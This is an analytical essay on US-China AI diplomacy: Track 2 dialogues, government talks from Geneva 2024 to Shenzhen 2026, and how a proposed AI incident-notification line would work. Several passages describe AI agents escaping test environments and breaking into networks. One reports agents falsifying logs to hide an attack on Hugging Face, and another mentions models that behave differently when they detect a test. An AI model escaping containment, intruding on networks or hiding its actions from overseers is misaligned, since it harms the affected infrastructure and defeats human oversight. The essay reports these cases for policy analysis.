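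Scott Kennedy, who takes part in a Track 2 dialogue on economics for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, values the meetings as a "road map" of each side's views and likely reactions. A delegate who repeats his government's position can still help the other side understand what to expect. Tse describes China's technology and policy circles as closely intertwined. A participant with official connections is a less reliable source on private opinion but is better placed to pass messages on.

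The participants also cannot make decisions for their governments, as the organisers concede. Kennedy said that the talks could buy time and prepare the ground but could not "fill that vacuum" left by governments. Some participants told KPBS that the Trump administration was less engaged with the dialogues than its predecessors. The proposals on military talks made progress because an official was waiting for the answer. Even recommendations signed by Turing Award winners are unlikely to have much effect if they reach no such official.

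The most serious objection is that China could use the talks to learn about American technology. Former American officials cited in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reply that talks on AI safety also give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This reply is fair for policy discussions but weaker for technical exchanges, because a good test of whether a model can break into a power station also shows how to get the model to try. Organisers can reduce the risk by having each side run its own tests, then comparing the types of failure without exchanging models, prompts or working attacks.

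### What a dialogue should record

Organisers publish statements and photographs, which show that a meeting took place. They would need other records to show that it changed something. They should record how many executives they invited from each kind of company and how many declined. If the seven leading companies declined every meeting on loss of control but accepted those on cyberattacks, we would learn something about their priorities.

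Organisers could also ask participants to answer questions anonymously before and after each meeting, such as how likely they think a loss of control is and whether they would accept a reciprocal slowdown. The answers would show whether anyone had changed their mind and whether company staff differed from academics. With only three executives in a room, even totals could reveal how one of them answered, so organisers would have to combine results from several meetings before publishing.

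Claims that a dialogue influenced policy need dated evidence. An organiser who thinks a definition from a dialogue reached a Chinese standard should keep the dated draft, check whether officials had already used the wording, and note who briefed which office. The strongest evidence would come from a company. If an engineer learned of a test at a meeting and his firm ran it on its next model, the firm could confirm this without revealing what its chief executive said in private.

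## What government channels have achieved

Neither government is committed to an idea from an unofficial meeting until its officials adopt it. They can do so through government channels, also called Track 1, which are talks or notification lines between serving American and Chinese officials. The two governments held one round of AI talks under Joe Biden and at least one under Donald Trump. Both administrations said afterwards that Xi Jinping had agreed people should stay in charge of certain military decisions. In September 2026 the governments agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents, but by early December there was no public sign that the warning line existed.

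### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry led the Chinese side. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

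The presidents made more progress six months later. In Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's written account. The United States, Britain and France had already made similar pledges, and in May an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to do the same.

Both governments gave up little by making the statement, since neither is known to have wanted a machine to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They announced no way to verify compliance. The statement also covers only that decision, not the software that detects an incoming missile or recommends a response. A president with ten minutes to act on a computer's warning would still have formal control, even if he had no real chance to question the warning. But Beijing made the commitment while the heads of Chinese AI companies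 were saying almost nothing about catastrophic risk, so their silence did not prevent a narrow official agreement.

### Talks move to the trade negotiators

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. That month his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two countries were discussing guardrails for the most powerful models, and that he did not think they would be if China were leading, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said on 19 May that the presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between the two governments. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the meeting, planned for four months after that announcement,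 as the first AI dialogue under Trump. It would also be the first since the Geneva talks 28 months earlier.

This time trade negotiators led the talks. Analysts at Fudan University thought this practical because the trade teams met often and had a stable channel, but they expected the talks to lean towards trade questions such as export controls. The Americans, however, kept chip controls out. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan on 20 September and proposed that each country alert the other to AI incidents. A Xinhua report in China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), gave the subject only one sentence and did not mention alerts.

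Beijing accepted the idea within a week. The two governments published separate accounts of what they had agreed when Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts, and Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* adds a 28 September statement by China's commerce ministry.

| Point | American account | Chinese account |
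|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026"; the commerce ministry said before the end of November |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
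| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | China respects the American wording |
| Who is in charge | Not stated in the passage on AI | He and Bessent, under the existing trade consultations; they had already held a first session |

The two accounts agree on the substance, which is encouraging because it is unusual. The difference in terminology could still cause trouble. Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI, while researchers use it for systems far more capable than people. An official who took the term in the researchers' sense could conclude that an "SI incident" was not yet possible and that there was nothing to report. China's foreign ministry said only that it "attaches importance" to the American position on the wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

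Both accounts also left out most of the details the channel would need to work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it, or what each side would tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investor whom AFP interviewed, wanted to know whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would be at each end of the channel.

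Neither president presented the deal as a step towards slowing down. Mint reported that before the summit Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Xi spoke publicly about keeping AI development under human control, which is compatible with Trump's account of China's position but doesn't confirm it. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, then warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". He was ruling out the sort of arrangement Beijing says it prefers, in which the United Nations leads on AI.

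### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen summit

In October the US and Chinese governments were discussing whether AI cooperation could be one of the results of their presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). On 10 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and to have a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes his warning that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the countries. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that he did not commit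 to slowing AI development.

An exchange on testing would go further than anything the Geneva talks produced. Chinese and American testers could, for example, compare their methods for checking whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test. Any later agreement to limit AI would need common measurements of this kind, although the two governments could share them for years without limiting AI.

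Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, in The Straits Times, reports that he described it in two ways. He said that people should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that "no major military operation" should start without a person involved.

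These are different rules. A general who approves an operation in which drones then choose their own targets has complied with the second rule, but arguably not with the first. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An algorithm must not decide about life and death") also asked whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike.

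Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites Xinhua as reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. But Centrum.cz found no specific military limits in the Chinese foreign ministry's report of the meeting, and VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that no written statement contained the understanding on military AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) added that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

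The Shenzhen understanding therefore covers more than the 2024 statement but is much less firmly established. Biden's White House put the nuclear commitment in writing, whereas the evidence for the wider one is a television interview with an official who wanted to present the trip as a success. The subject still deserves a written rule, because commanders could take part in every decision while leaving most of them to AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions, and that without defined limits commanders under pressure could come to rely on its recommendations.

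### Whether the November meeting took place

The dialogue that both governments promised for November probably did not take place, at least between the officials in charge. Kanchwala, relaying the South China Morning Post on 3 December, reported that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen, and that the status of the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear.

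Lower-level officials may have met about AI without announcing it. But the commerce ministry did announce a video meeting of the new Board of Trade, which the two governments had set up to discuss tariffs, on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The ministry would probably have mentioned a session on AI too.

The governments could also count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) had taken the White House's wording to mean their November meeting. On that interpretation the governments met the deadline, but the conversation lasted an hour and also had to cover trade, farming and Iran, so there was little time to discuss testing methods or the definition of an incident.

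### How incident notification would work

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA what setting up the line would require. Each government would first require its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then agree on how serious an incident must be before one has to notify the other. Technical staff in existing AI safety bodies or new regulators would run the line. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent that gained unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country.

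The first step is less complete than the summit announcements suggest. California's 2025 law on advanced AI gives developers 15 days to report most serious incidents to a state office, not to the federal government. Since November 2025, China has required operators to report major cybersecurity incidents within hours, but its rules are aimed mainly at the operators of damaged networks. They would not clearly apply to a developer whose agent had damaged someone else's network.

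Choosing the staff would also take some care. The American body that tests advanced models belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces the chip controls. China's CnAISDA mainly represents the country abroad, so the Cyberspace Administration of China, which can already demand information from companies, might be a better choice.

If an AI agent escaped from an American company's test environment and broke into the network of a Chinese electricity company, engineers in China might see hundreds of coordinated logins from American servers. They would have reason to suspect the US military rather than a failed experiment. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that it was unclear how either government would assure the other in such a case that it was not attacking deliberately.

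The company would notice the escape, stop the agent and, with a working line, call a duty officer in Washington. Access to another country's power grid would be above any sensible threshold, so the duty officer would send Beijing the time of the break-in, the addresses the agent used, the accounts it opened and the time the company shut it down. Chinese technicians would compare these details with their own records. If the logins stopped at the reported time and the technicians found the accounts in the reported places, the Chinese government would have some evidence besides an American official's word.

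A deliberate attacker could also claim to have had an accident, so the value of a warning depends on how often one would follow an accident and how often one would follow a deliberate attack. Suppose Chinese officials at first think there is a 60 per cent chance that the attack is deliberate. Suppose also that the United States would send a prompt and checkable warning after 80 per cent of accidents but only 10 per cent of deliberate attacks, because the details would expose its methods. A warning would then lower the officials' estimate that the attack is deliberate to about 16 per cent.

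If no warning comes, the chance rises to 87 per cent. Before the line existed, Chinese officials would have learned nothing from Washington's silence. Once they expect a call after an accident, the lack of one makes the accident look like an attack. A government that sets up such a line and fails to use it could be worse off than if it had never had one.

The company may not know what its agent has done. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, but according to OpenAI's technical report, the company did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. VOA notes that the agents had tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. If companies are this slow, and only 10 per cent of accidents lead to a warning on the first day, Chinese officials should keep their estimate at 60 per cent whether or not they receive a warning. The country under attack should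 therefore be able to use the line to ask a question. If Beijing had called, Washington would have known which companies to ring, which might have saved days.

Open-weight models create a gap that better monitoring by developers cannot close. If someone in Brazil downloads a Chinese model and runs it as an agent that breaks into an American hospital's network, the developer will have no record of it, so Beijing will have nothing to report. The two governments could still use the line to compare what they know about the model.

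Experts disagree slightly about the threshold. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. That threshold is narrower than Triolo's and would exclude an agent that entered a power company's network and did nothing. It is a safer starting point if officials fear too many calls, but it would miss the cases where an explanation is most useful, before any damage is done. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thought an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

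The line will also fail if nobody answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications. Technicians exchanging server addresses may find it easier than ministers to keep talking in a crisis, because their calls carry less political meaning. Triolo thought the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. If Beijing used an American report to find a weakness in an American laboratory, the Americans would send few more reports.

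### What depends on the executives' silence

An incident notification line is worth having even if no one in China worries about extinction. A government that thinks AI is an ordinary tool still doesn't want an American AI agent in its power grid, or a war over a Chinese company's mistake. Chinese leaders have these interests whether executives are hiding their fears (the constraint reading) or have none (the unconcern reading).

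The reason for the silence affects how well the first step would work. Executives who keep quiet because they fear officials may also hide incidents from them, particularly if reporting one could cost their company a licence. A rule protecting companies that report promptly would help. Unconcerned executives would have less reason to hide incidents but might not look hard enough to detect an escape, so they would need to be required to monitor their agents as well as report incidents.

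A negotiated slowdown is much more demanding than an incident line. The Party-state would have to prefer a joint limit to racing ahead alone, most plausibly because it was concerned about catastrophe, and each government would need a way to check that the other was complying. An incident line would not provide that check, because it carries only what a government chooses to send. Inspectors would have to find concealed violations, such as a large training run in an undeclared data centre.

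However, officials could learn about each other by using the line. If a Chinese company's agent escaped and Beijing reported it fully within hours, despite some embarrassment, American officials would have better evidence of how China handles loss of control than executives' speeches could provide. Officials would also learn something from a government that reported only other people's accidents.

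### Whether September was close to the limit

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the limited results of September may already be close to the most the current relationship allows. He argues that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes any cooperation difficult. He still thinks talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

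Events that autumn mostly supported his view. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The AI dialogue missed its deadline or met it only nominally. Chan told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

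Chan thought Trump was willing to approve talks because he was confident the United States was ahead, and in May Bessent had said much the same about the government as a whole. This suggests that if China closes the gap, it might become more willing to discuss limits just as Washington loses interest.

Those who expect more from government channels usually expect progress to be slow. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November but thought a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University wanted the governments to start by telling each other how they see the risks and what each can do about them at home. Neither step requires the countries to stop competing.

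A frightening incident could also change what governments are willing to do. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, when messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive. They signed the partial test ban treaty less than seven weeks later. The hotline did not produce the treaty, which they had been negotiating for years, but the crisis had given both leaders a reason to want agreements. Governments that wait for an AI incident to give them a similar reason are taking a considerable risk, because the first one could do serious harm.

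American politics could help sooner. The incoming Democratic Congress could pass a law requiring companies to report serious incidents to the federal government, which would supply the American half of Triolo's first step. An analyst told CNA that Trump's midterm losses have left him less able to deliver what he promises Xi. However, he needs no treaty and little money to staff a telephone line.

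McGuire is probably right about limits on AI development, at least while Trump is president. He may be too pessimistic about incidents, because the September agreement was so incomplete that the governments could improve it substantially without trusting each other more than they already claim to. They could define an incident, name the two offices and make a test call. These tasks are small enough for officials to finish before Trump and Xi meet again, which they expect to do in Miami in December.
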